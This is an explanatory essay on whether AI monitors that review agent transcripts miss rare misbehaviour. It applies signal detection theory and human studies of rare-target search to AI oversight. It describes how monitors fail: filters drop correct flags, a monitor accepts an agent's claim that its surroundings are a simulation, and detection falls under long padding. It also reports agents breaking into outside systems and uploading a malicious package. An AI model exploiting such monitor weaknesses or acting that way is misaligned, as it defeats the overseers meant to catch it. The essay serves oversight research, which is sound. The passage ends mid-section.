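# Do AI monitors see what they expect and miss rare misbehaviour?

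## What an AI monitor does, and four ways expectation could make it miss

An AI monitor is a language model that reads records of another AI system's work and flags possible misbehaviour. The monitored system is usually an agent, a model that runs commands, edits files and calls other software to carry out a task with little or no human supervision. AI companies use agents heavily in their own research and engineering, which produces more records than their staff could read, so they give most of the reading to monitors. Nearly everything the monitors read is harmless. People in comparable jobs, such as airport baggage screeners and radiologists, miss targets more often when targets are rare, and people keeping watch sometimes report what they expected to find. If AI monitors share that tendency, they are weakest at catching the rare misbehaviour they are meant to find.

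### From agent to reviewer

An engineer might ask an agent to clear failed jobs off a shared computing cluster. The agent reasons in text about what to do, issues a command, reads the output and repeats the process, perhaps for hours. The written record is called the transcript, and often a monitor reads it only afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this "offline" arrangement, in which any harm has already happened by the time the transcript is read. A real-time monitor can block a command before it runs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added one to its high-risk tests in the summer of 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

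Monitors don't read every transcript. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes the company's offline pipeline for monitoring its own staff's use of agents. One monitor reads what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and covers the most common agent software without sampling. Another also reads the prompts. It takes a 25% sample of the exchanges in which an agent in that software took an action, 0.2% or less of other traffic, and everything the first monitor flagged. Sampling 25% of these exchanges can reach much more than 25% of transcripts, because a transcript usually contains many actions, and each new prompt includes the history so far. If the draws are independent, a transcript with ten such exchanges has a 94% chance of being read at least once. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report,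 lists a newer monitor model at similar sampling rates.

The monitor receives a prompt containing instructions, the transcript, and a format for the answer. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that other agents try to recruit into breaking a rule. Its monitor is given the rule and the agent's history, and is asked whether the agent has shared a protected value or agreed to share it. It is told to write some reasoning, then a suspicion score from 0 to 10. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means having no idea, and its monitor is advised to treat the score as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately.

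The developer turns scores into decisions by choosing a threshold, and the system flags every transcript that scores above it. Some monitors return only a yes or no instead. The threshold is then implicit in the model, and developers can change it only indirectly, for instance by rewording the prompt.

The monitors in Anthropic's pipeline flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of internal traffic, depending on the monitor and its version. That is still far more than people can read, so a second automated stage filters out common sources of false alarms, removing 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. This stage then summarizes the rest and sends the most concerning cases to researchers, who review about 50 transcripts a week and decide which to escalate.

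A case can drop out at any of these steps, and two similar to the cluster example did. On two occasions Claude Mythos Preview, the model assessed in the April document, inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage surfaced neither, which Anthropic attributes to that stage's emphasis on other, higher-risk kinds of behaviour. Anthropic also says some of its staff dismissed correct flags on faulty training environments as false alarms. GovAI finds the published hit rates insufficient because they mostly describe the first flag, when what matters is how many cases reach a person and how many of those the person escalates. In one small test of the second stage, Anthropic slipped five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the stage surfaced four of them.

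A monitor's flag rate doesn't show how rare real misbehaviour is, because flags include false alarms and leave out misses. A better indication comes from a search that Anthropic described in September 2026, after Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them (about 2%) to a Claude model for review. It found only the four incidents it already knew of, which involved seven runs in all, or one in about 69 million. The search was deliberately broad but looked for one severe kind of event, so milder misbehaviour is surely more common than that. Still, most agent work is ordinary coding and data handling that gives little occasion for harm, and developers train their models against causing it. The prevalence of serious misbehaviour in live traffic should therefore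 be well under 1%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to describe an observer who must say "yes" or "no" on uncertain evidence. In this theory, the observer reduces the evidence to a single number, its strength, and says "yes" when that number passes a cut-off. The number tends to be higher when a target is present but varies from case to case. For a monitor, the target is misbehaviour and "yes" is a flag. Flagging real misbehaviour is a hit, and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging a harmless transcript is a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged is a correct rejection.

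In the standard version the evidence follows two normal distributions of equal spread, one for harmless cases and one for true ones. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off measured from the midpoint between the means, so that c = 0 is neutral and a positive c demands stronger evidence before a "yes". With Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x,

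hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Write z for the inverse of Φ, and the same relations run backwards, from the rates that an experimenter counts to the two quantities behind them: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, works through an observer with 47 hits on 60 target trials and 21 false alarms on 60 others. The rates are 78% and 35%, which give a d′ of 1.17 and a c of −0.20, a slight lean towards "yes". (Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the harmless distribution and so gets 0.385 for the same cut-off.)

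A hit rate of 100% makes d′ infinite, which is a practical problem for monitors because their tests often contain few true cases. The usual correction adds half a trial to every cell of the table. Anthropic's monitor caught five attacks out of five in an internal exercise, so with this correction it would count as catching 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

The two quantities are measured separately because a single accuracy figure mixes them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit another assistant's recommendations. They found that longer accounts of the assistant's supposed checks shifted the criterion towards rejection, while detection of planted errors stayed near its ceiling. The hit rate alone would not have shown this shift. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to chatbots,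 counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and refusal of a safe one as a false alarm.

### The best criterion for a rare event

Where should the cut-off go? By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is a true one equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p) at prevalence p, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this strength of evidence is under the two distributions. For two normal distributions of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at evidence x (measured from the midpoint, like c) is e raised to the power d′x. An observer who wants as few errors as possible says "yes" once the odds pass 1. Taking logarithms, that happens at

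c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If the two errors have different costs, the odds need to pass the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, and the logarithm of that ratio joins the numerator:

c = ( ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln[cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] ) / d′

The table applies this to an observer with d′ = 2.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
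|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

Sensitivity is the same in every row, and so is the AUROC (the probability that a random true case scores above a random harmless one), at 0.92. But an observer who follows the best available rule catches 84% of targets when they make up half the cases and about 10% when they make up one in a hundred.

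Among 10,000 transcripts with 100 true cases, the ideal observer's cut-off at 2.3 produces about 90 misses and 5 false alarms, or 95 errors in all. The neutral cut-off would reduce the misses to 16 but raise the false alarms to about 1,570. A monitor that never flagged anything would make 100 errors, five more than the ideal observer.

Counting errors equally means that missing a real act of sabotage is no worse than wasting a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and hardly anyone who runs a monitor believes that. If a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the two logarithms cancel at 1% prevalence, c returns to 0 and the hit rate returns to 84%. With that weighting, the errors per 10,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 3,140 false alarms for the neutral cut-off and about 8,940 for the strict one. So an observer can miss nine in ten rare events without any fault of perception,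 because its cut-off suits a weighting that understates the harm of a miss. A developer who tunes a monitor for accuracy on natural traffic uses that same weighting. Higher sensitivity reduces the effect considerably. With d′ = 4, the cut-off for equally weighted errors at 1% prevalence still catches 80% of rare events.

If a suspicion score were a well-calibrated probability, the same arithmetic would put the threshold at 50 out of 100 when a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and at 1 when a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. But a calibrated score has to reflect the prevalence of misbehaviour, and if the prompt gives no base rate, the model has to supply its own.

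Human observers shift their criterion in the direction the formula prescribes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Landy notes that people generally shift less than is optimal, and that baggage screeners are in an awkward position because the rarity of bombs favours a strict criterion, while the harm from missing one favours a lax one.

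The equal-spread assumption is doubtful for language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested how well three models told correct facts from incorrect ones over 168,000 trials. He checked the assumption by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate) as the cut-off moved. Equal spreads give a line of slope 1. The instruction-trained models gave slopes between 0.52 and 0.63, so the evidence varied much more for one kind of fact than for the other. A d′ computed from a single pair of rates then changes even when only the cut-off has moved. The table is therefore a guide to direction and rough size, and a careful test of a monitor needs several cut-offs.

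### Four hypotheses

"The monitor sees what it expects" could describe at least four different faults. Testing for them takes different experiments, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The phrase "see what they expect" most naturally suggests that a monitor's learned prior overrides its input. A model learns in training what usually follows what, and a monitor might report the usual thing when the transcript contains something else. For example, an agent might write that all tests passed when the log above shows one failure, and the monitor might then report that every test passed. A fair experiment would use pairs of transcripts that differ only in the decisive detail, which fits the usual pattern in one and breaks it in the other. If the prior overrides the input, the monitor should make more errors on the transcripts that break the pattern, and those errors should lean towards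 the usual answer, even when both kinds of transcript are equally common and the question asks about that detail. Equal accuracy on both kinds would count against this explanation, and errors that don't lean towards the usual answer would suggest that the task is simply hard.

A strict criterion can produce the same result, since a monitor that is reluctant to flag anything will also miss the unusual detail. One way to avoid this problem is to show the monitor both versions together and ask which contains the failure, so that it has to choose one even if it is generally reluctant to flag. Another is to examine the model's internal activity. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on models judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not.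 In such a case, the model has registered the information but its answer doesn't reflect it, which is a different fault from never registering it.

Anthropic's incident review describes a case related to this hypothesis. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. When Anthropic ran new offline monitors over the transcript, they missed the incident because they accepted the agent's account that nothing real was at stake. An expectation did override evidence, but it came from the transcript and not from training, so the case reveals little about learned priors.

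Alternatively, the assigned task may narrow what the monitor reports. The human counterpart is inattentional blindness, in which people fail to report something in plain view because their attention is on another job. The two job-deletion incidents look like this at the level of the pipeline, because the first stage flagged the deletions and a filter built around more serious risks discarded the flags. An experimenter could test a single monitor by giving it the same transcripts under two instructions, one asking for a specific kind of violation and the other for anything a supervisor would want to know. If the monitor reports an unlisted problem under the broad instruction but omits it under the narrow one, that supports the hypothesis. If it reports the problem equally often under both, or misses it under both, the instructions are not the cause. If a monitor given the narrow instruction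 omits the problem but mentions it when asked afterwards, it had the information and was arguably doing as instructed.

Rarity itself may also raise the monitor's criterion for flagging, which is the prevalence effect. Signal detection theory predicts that as true cases become rarer, misses should rise and false alarms should fall, while sensitivity (d′) stays the same. If neither rate changes, the hypothesis fails. If misses rise but false alarms don't fall, sensitivity has dropped, and a higher criterion alone can't explain the misses.

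It is not obvious how a monitor would learn that misbehaviour is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which people's criterion rose only when they were told after answering whether they had been right. Without feedback the shift sometimes vanished, and in some classification tasks it reversed. A monitor typically reads each transcript in a fresh call, with no memory of earlier transcripts and no feedback on its answers. Prevalence could still affect its judgements if the prompt states a base rate or presents many cases together, or if training has led the model to assume that agents mostly behave. Prevalence can also affect what gets flagged through the staff, who may raise the threshold until reviewers have time to check the flags. The resulting misses would look just like a prevalence effect, even though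 the model's scores had not changed.

Stating the base rate gives the cleanest test, because theory fixes both the direction and the size of the correct response. Lowering the stated rate from 50% to 1% should reduce the log-odds of a "yes" by 4.6, however strong the evidence is. In Laubrock's authorship task, the log-odds of models with only pretraining shifted by less than the change in the stated rate called for, and those of most models further trained as assistants shifted by more. A monitor that overreacted in this way to a low base rate would demand more evidence before flagging misbehaviour than even the equal-cost rule requires.

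Last, detection may decline as the watch or the transcript gets longer. In people this is called the vigilance decrement, and it builds up over many items and a long time. A monitor that starts afresh with each call carries nothing over from earlier ones, so the nearest equivalent is the length of what it reads in one call. Anthropic tested this on 20 difficult attack transcripts. Its current monitor caught 87% of them without padding and 63% with 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity in front. A hit rate that stayed flat as the padding grew would refute the hypothesis. A falling one does not quite prove it, because padding also makes the misbehaviour a smaller part of what the monitor reads, which is a kind of rarity. The false alarm rate on harmless transcripts of the same length is the deciding figure. If it holds steady while hits fall, sensitivity has declined with length.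 If it falls too, at least part of the change is a stricter criterion for flagging.

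## Experiments on people watching for rare events

Psychologists studied all four of these faults in people long before anyone used a language model as a monitor. In 1949, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman ran the classic experiment showing that learned expectations can override what people see. They flashed playing cards at 28 students, starting at a hundredth of a second and lengthening the exposure until the student named the card correctly. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts. Students recognised ordinary cards after 28 milliseconds on average and miscoloured ones after 114. Before recognising a miscoloured card correctly, nearly all the students at least once mistook it for a normal one, calling a black three of hearts a three of spades or a red three of hearts. Some compromised and described the card as brown or purple.

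The expectation weakened quickly, though. Students who had not yet recognised a miscoloured card needed about 360 milliseconds to recognise their first, while those who had already recognised two or three needed about 84. The cards were also shown so briefly that the students had little evidence, and relying on experience is sensible in that situation. In later experiments, people still missed things even when they could look for as long as they liked.

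### Misses rise as targets become rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the modern form of the result in 2005. Their volunteers searched cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rayed luggage, for a tool such as a hammer. They answered "present" or "absent" in their own time and learned after each answer whether it was right. As mentioned earlier, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%. Wolfe's group later used simulated X-ray images of bags. Wolfe recounts in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives when 20 of 40 bags held one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 20 of 1,000 did.

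Many laboratories have since repeated this. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare (usually 2% to 5% of trials) with one where they appeared on about half of trials. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations; psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Their sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. The criterion shift grew with the difference in prevalence between the two conditions.

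The average of 1.8 is probably too high, though the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often happens when weak results stay unpublished, and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

A target can also be rare because it is an uncommon kind of item. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by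 roughly the same number of percentage points.

Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, since nobody controlled their appearance as a laboratory would. But it would be an odd coincidence if difficulty tracked rarity that regularly. The relation matters for any search that covers several kinds of target, because a searcher could have a respectable overall hit rate and still be very poor at finding the rarest kind. For instance, cancer shows up in about 0.5% of mammograms, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

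### Why people miss rare targets

A person may miss a target because they stopped looking too soon, demanded too much evidence, pressed the wrong key, looked at the target without recognising it, or were thinking about something else. Experiments support each of these explanations.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually raised and lowered the prevalence of targets over 1,000 trials of simulated baggage search. People's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to answer "present" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes two separate settings, the evidence a person requires before calling an item a target and the time they will spend on a display before giving up (the quitting threshold). When targets are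 rare, people require more evidence and give up sooner. Consistent with this, the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per display as prevalence falls.

Perhaps people missed rare targets only because they answered too fast. After hundreds of "absent" answers in a row, a person may press the key by habit while still registering the target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), with 20 observers looking for tools among other objects. Half of the observers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Nobody got any feedback, so an observer who corrected a miss had noticed it unaided.

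| Targets missed when present on | 50% of trials | 10% of trials | 2% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers who could not correct | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Observers who could correct, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| The same observers, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The observers used 94% of their corrections to take back misses, so they had seen many of the targets that they "missed". Misses after correction still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, so the data don't quite support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors once people can correct them. The group had ten people with only 20 rare targets each, so the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real effect of that size.

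The role of slips depends on the search. Rich and colleagues found in 2008 that forcing people to wait before answering removed the prevalence effect when the target stood out at a glance, but not when they had to find a T among Ls, where they seemed to be ending the search too early. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed drivers dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether each clip contained a hazard. The drivers missed more than twice as many hazards when 4% of clips contained one as when 50% did. The miss rate was still elevated in a further experiment where they could change each answer before moving on, so slips can't fully explain the result. Quitting early can't explain it either, since every clip ended by itself, but a stricter criterion for reporting a hazard can.

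Hout and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, tried to rule out both slips and early quitting as explanations for missed rare targets. People searched for two kinds of object at once, one common and one rare, and a target was present on half of all trials, so pressing "absent" never became a habit. In some of the experiments, the pictures appeared in a rapid stream that viewers couldn't cut short. People still missed the rare kind more often. In an ordinary search with eye tracking, people who looked straight at a rare target failed to detect it on 12% to 34% of trials. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also argues against early quitting as the explanation in moving displays.

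The newest explanation is mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. They followed a quarter of the trials with a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The measure relies on people reporting honestly, and someone who suspects a mistake might blame a lapse of attention. The team withheld feedback to limit this problem, but Fleck and Mitroff had shown that people can notice their own errors without it.

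These explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably varies by task. Some could apply to a language model more readily than others. A model can't make motor errors and has no obvious equivalent of daydreaming, but it could well require more evidence before reporting a target, or process a detail without recognising what it means.

### Airport screeners and radiologists

Professionals also miss more threats when threats are rare, so the effect does not seem to arise only because volunteers know that nothing depends on their answers. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners as part of the screeners' final evaluation. The screeners missed a larger share of the threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size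 of the criterion shift.

The best evidence from real work comes from a breast screening service in Boston. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms to the normal workflow over nine months. Half showed biopsy-confirmed cancers, and half came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. The researchers added the cases slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months after the last case, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours.

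The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers that someone missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers and the other eight by at least one. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The formulas given earlier convert these rates to a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, a shift in the expected direction. But sensitivity (d′) also differs, at 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, which a shift in criterion alone would not produce. Fifty cancers are too few to show that the difference in d′ is real. If it is, something besides prevalence may have helped the laboratory readers, who knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting. Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in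 more than prevalence, but argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They also say that a cleaner design is impossible, because readers would notice if half the patients in a clinic had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal images.

In 2003, an earlier laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no effect on accuracy, and Fleck and Mitroff cited it as evidence that radiology might be unaffected. But Gur's team measured accuracy by the AUROC, which doesn't depend on where a reader places the cut-off. When they reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the cut-off had moved. An unchanged AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that people or monitors will keep catching rare cases.

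Evans and colleagues also suggested that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to measure how many cancers their staff miss. Without such cases, a hospital learns of a miss only if the cancer is found later.

### Long watches

Besides varying how often a target appears, researchers have studied how detection changes as a watch goes on. This research on vigilance began with Norman Mackworth, who studied why radar operators missed faint signals and published his main results in 1948. Mackworth sat people in front of a blank dial on which a pointer moved in small regular steps. Now and then the pointer jumped a double step, and the watcher had to report it. People reported fewer of the jumps as the two-hour watch went on, with a clear decline after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, note that a telephone call in the middle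 of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance helped, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether tired watchers see less or only report less. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people's criterion for reporting a target becomes stricter during a watch while their sensitivity holds. Their participants hadn't shown the usual decline in detections, however, which weakens their case. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor, using a version of the clock test, concluded that sensitivity falls. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested whether changes during a watch depend on how common targets are. They showed a row of six disks every two seconds, and the target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger. Targets appeared on between 2% and 36% of trials. Sensitivity didn't change over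 time, but the criterion became stricter, and more so when targets were rare. Some of what looks like fatigue may therefore be people learning that targets are rare.

Attention can also lapse altogether. A person who isn't looking at the dial has neither a strict criterion nor poor eyesight, but the standard formulas can't tell the difference. Suppose that on a share λ of trials the person's attention lapses and they guess "yes" with probability g. Then

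hit rate = (1 − λ) Φ(d′/2 − c) + λg

false alarm rate = (1 − λ) Φ(−d′/2 − c) + λg

An observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and a criterion (c) of 0.5 catches 84% of targets, with 2.3% false alarms. If the same observer lapses on a fifth of trials and always answers "no" during a lapse, the rates fall to 67% and 1.8%. A researcher applying the usual formulas to those rates would get a d′ of 2.5 and a c of 0.82, and would report lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion even though neither had changed.

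McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated three possible causes of the decline in detection during a watch. They varied the strength of the target and plotted the share of "yes" answers against it, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion for answering "yes" moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because a lapsing observer misses even obvious targets. They compared the start and end of a watch in 99 young adults and found evidence of all three. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*,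 used a different task and also attributed the decline to changes in the criterion rather than in sensitivity.

Reading a transcript is more like judging figures than watching a dial, so a study of judging figures is more relevant. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people columns of three-digit readings, a new column every 1.5 seconds, and asked whether each column came from a "signal" source with a different average. Signals made up 20% of trials. In the last four minutes, people lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often than in the first four, but they also estimated the averages more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, and the rates of "yes" answers hardly moved. Earlier studies of symbolic tasks disagree widely, and one found that detection improved with time.

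The most popular explanation for why people detect less as a watch goes on is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises this explanation as a vague, qualitative model at best, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decline as an open question. This makes it hard to predict from the human research whether an AI monitor reading a very long transcript would show a similar decline.

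### Blindness to the unexpected

People can also miss easily visible events soon after they start watching. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked viewers to count the passes between basketball players in a short film. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game.

The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* calls a 2013 study by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe perhaps the best known of its kind. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five sets of chest scans. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists (83%) did not report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. Wolfe (2022) describes such failures as a "normal blindness", far milder than clinical blindness but universal.

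A fair objection to using a gorilla as the test is that it isn't a medical finding. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid one in fingerprints and found that professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They interpret this as a by-product of skill, because experts have learned to ignore details that don't help them match prints. If they are right, the blindness is mostly harmless, at least as long as the details experts ignore don't matter to the job.

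In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams and colleagues gave 50 radiologists scans to check for lung cancer. The final case also showed a breast mass 9 centimetres across, and 66% of the radiologists didn't report it. When the team asked 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, 3% missed the mass. Experience did not predict who missed it. The same comparison of narrow and broad instructions would test an AI monitor.

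### When rarity widens a category

In 2018 David Levari and colleagues reported an effect opposite to the low-prevalence effect. Volunteers saw dots one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. When the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People also began to judge more faces as threatening, and more proposed experiments as unethical, when clear examples of each became rare. Levari's team named this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people adopted a laxer criterion as targets became rarer, whereas the low-prevalence effect would have made their criterion stricter.

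Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. The share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. With feedback, people became stricter about what counted as blue, and without it they became laxer. Sensitivity barely changed in either case. A second experiment, with shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave much the same result.

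Lyu and colleagues suggest that people notice how often they answer "yes" and, if they get feedback, which mistakes they make. If "yes" becomes rare, they may suspect that they are missing targets and start answering "yes" more readily. But when targets are rare, feedback shows them mostly false alarms. Suppose an observer misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of everything else. Over 1,000 trials with targets on half, the observer makes 80 errors of each kind. With targets on a tenth, the same observer makes 16 misses and 144 false alarms. The share of "yes" answers that are wrong rises from 16% to 63%, so feedback pushes the observer strongly towards answering "no".

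Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the test to visual search. People looked for a T among Ls, and the T was present on 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets and gave up sooner when targets were rare. Among the 98 who got no feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but false alarms rose when targets were rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues also found that the low-prevalence effect in their road clips depended on feedback after each trial.

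Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because observers in Fleck and Mitroff's study and in Dewis and colleagues' study missed more rare targets without any. In the pooled data, feedback after every trial adds about 0.97 standard deviations to the criterion shift. The overall average shift is 1.8, so the studies without such feedback must still average roughly 0.8 or more. A better guess is that people become strict when they are confident that targets are rare, however they came to know it. Fleck and Mitroff announced the prevalence on screen before each set of trials. Radiologists hear soon after starting work that few of their patients have cancer. Feedback is another way to learn the base rate, and its effect may last. In the shapes experiment, people who had feedback first stayed strict after it stopped.

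Concept change may lead a reviewer who sees almost no misconduct to treat ordinary lapses as violations. This adds false alarms and makes it hard to compare violation counts from different months.

### Remedies

Warning people that they tend to miss rare targets doesn't help much. Fleck and Mitroff warned their observers against answering "absent" automatically, but those who had no way to correct an answer still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Kosovicheva and colleagues told drivers about the prevalence effect, and it didn't help.

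*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. These included having people search in pairs, making them slow down, and mixing in other, more common targets. The only change that improved detection of rare targets was placing short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback between long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. People formed their idea of the prevalence during the bursts and kept it during the long stretches. The 125 airport screeners also did better on rare threats after such a burst than before it.

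But false alarms also rose, because the bursts made people readier to say "present" without making them better at telling weapons from harmless objects such as hairdryers. In baggage or cancer screening, finding more targets may still justify the extra false alarms. Misleading feedback has a similar effect. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers people were missing in a mammogram task, the participants became too ready to report cancer.

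The extra targets can also be spread through the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted trials with known targets, followed by feedback, into a search for rare ones, and people missed fewer of the rare ones. Unlike the bursts, these probes didn't change the criterion. Eye tracking suggested that they steered people's attention towards the features of the target in the probes. This limits the method, because the benefit for a particular target depended on how often the probes showed it, and practising on Ts helps little with finding Os.

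Other attempts to insert extra items have done worse. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) had people respond to an occasional red circle while they watched a moving display for other events, an idea borrowed from lifeguard training. The gap in detection between rare and common targets shrank, but only because people missed more of the common ones. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read every image.

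The most promising idea is "similarity search", tested in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. On every trial, participants pointed out the item that looked most like a target, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people with normal instructions showed a strong prevalence effect, and people using similarity search showed no detectable effect. A plausible explanation from signal detection theory is that someone who must always name the best candidate doesn't need a criterion for deciding whether a target is present, and can't end the search by answering "absent". But a screener who nominated one object in every bag would still have to choose which bags to open, and the expectation that nearly all of them are harmless could return at that point.

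## What the mathematics of rare events implies for any monitor

In most of the experiments on people, rarity caused misses by changing how the observer behaved. Rarity can also lead to misses when the monitor itself doesn't change. When misbehaviour is rare enough, even a good monitor's alerts are mostly false, and a developer who raises the threshold to remove the false alerts also loses true ones.

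### From prevalence to precision

Suppose a monitor reads N transcripts, of which a share p contain misbehaviour, and has a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F. It raises NpH true alerts and N(1 − p)F false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is therefore

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

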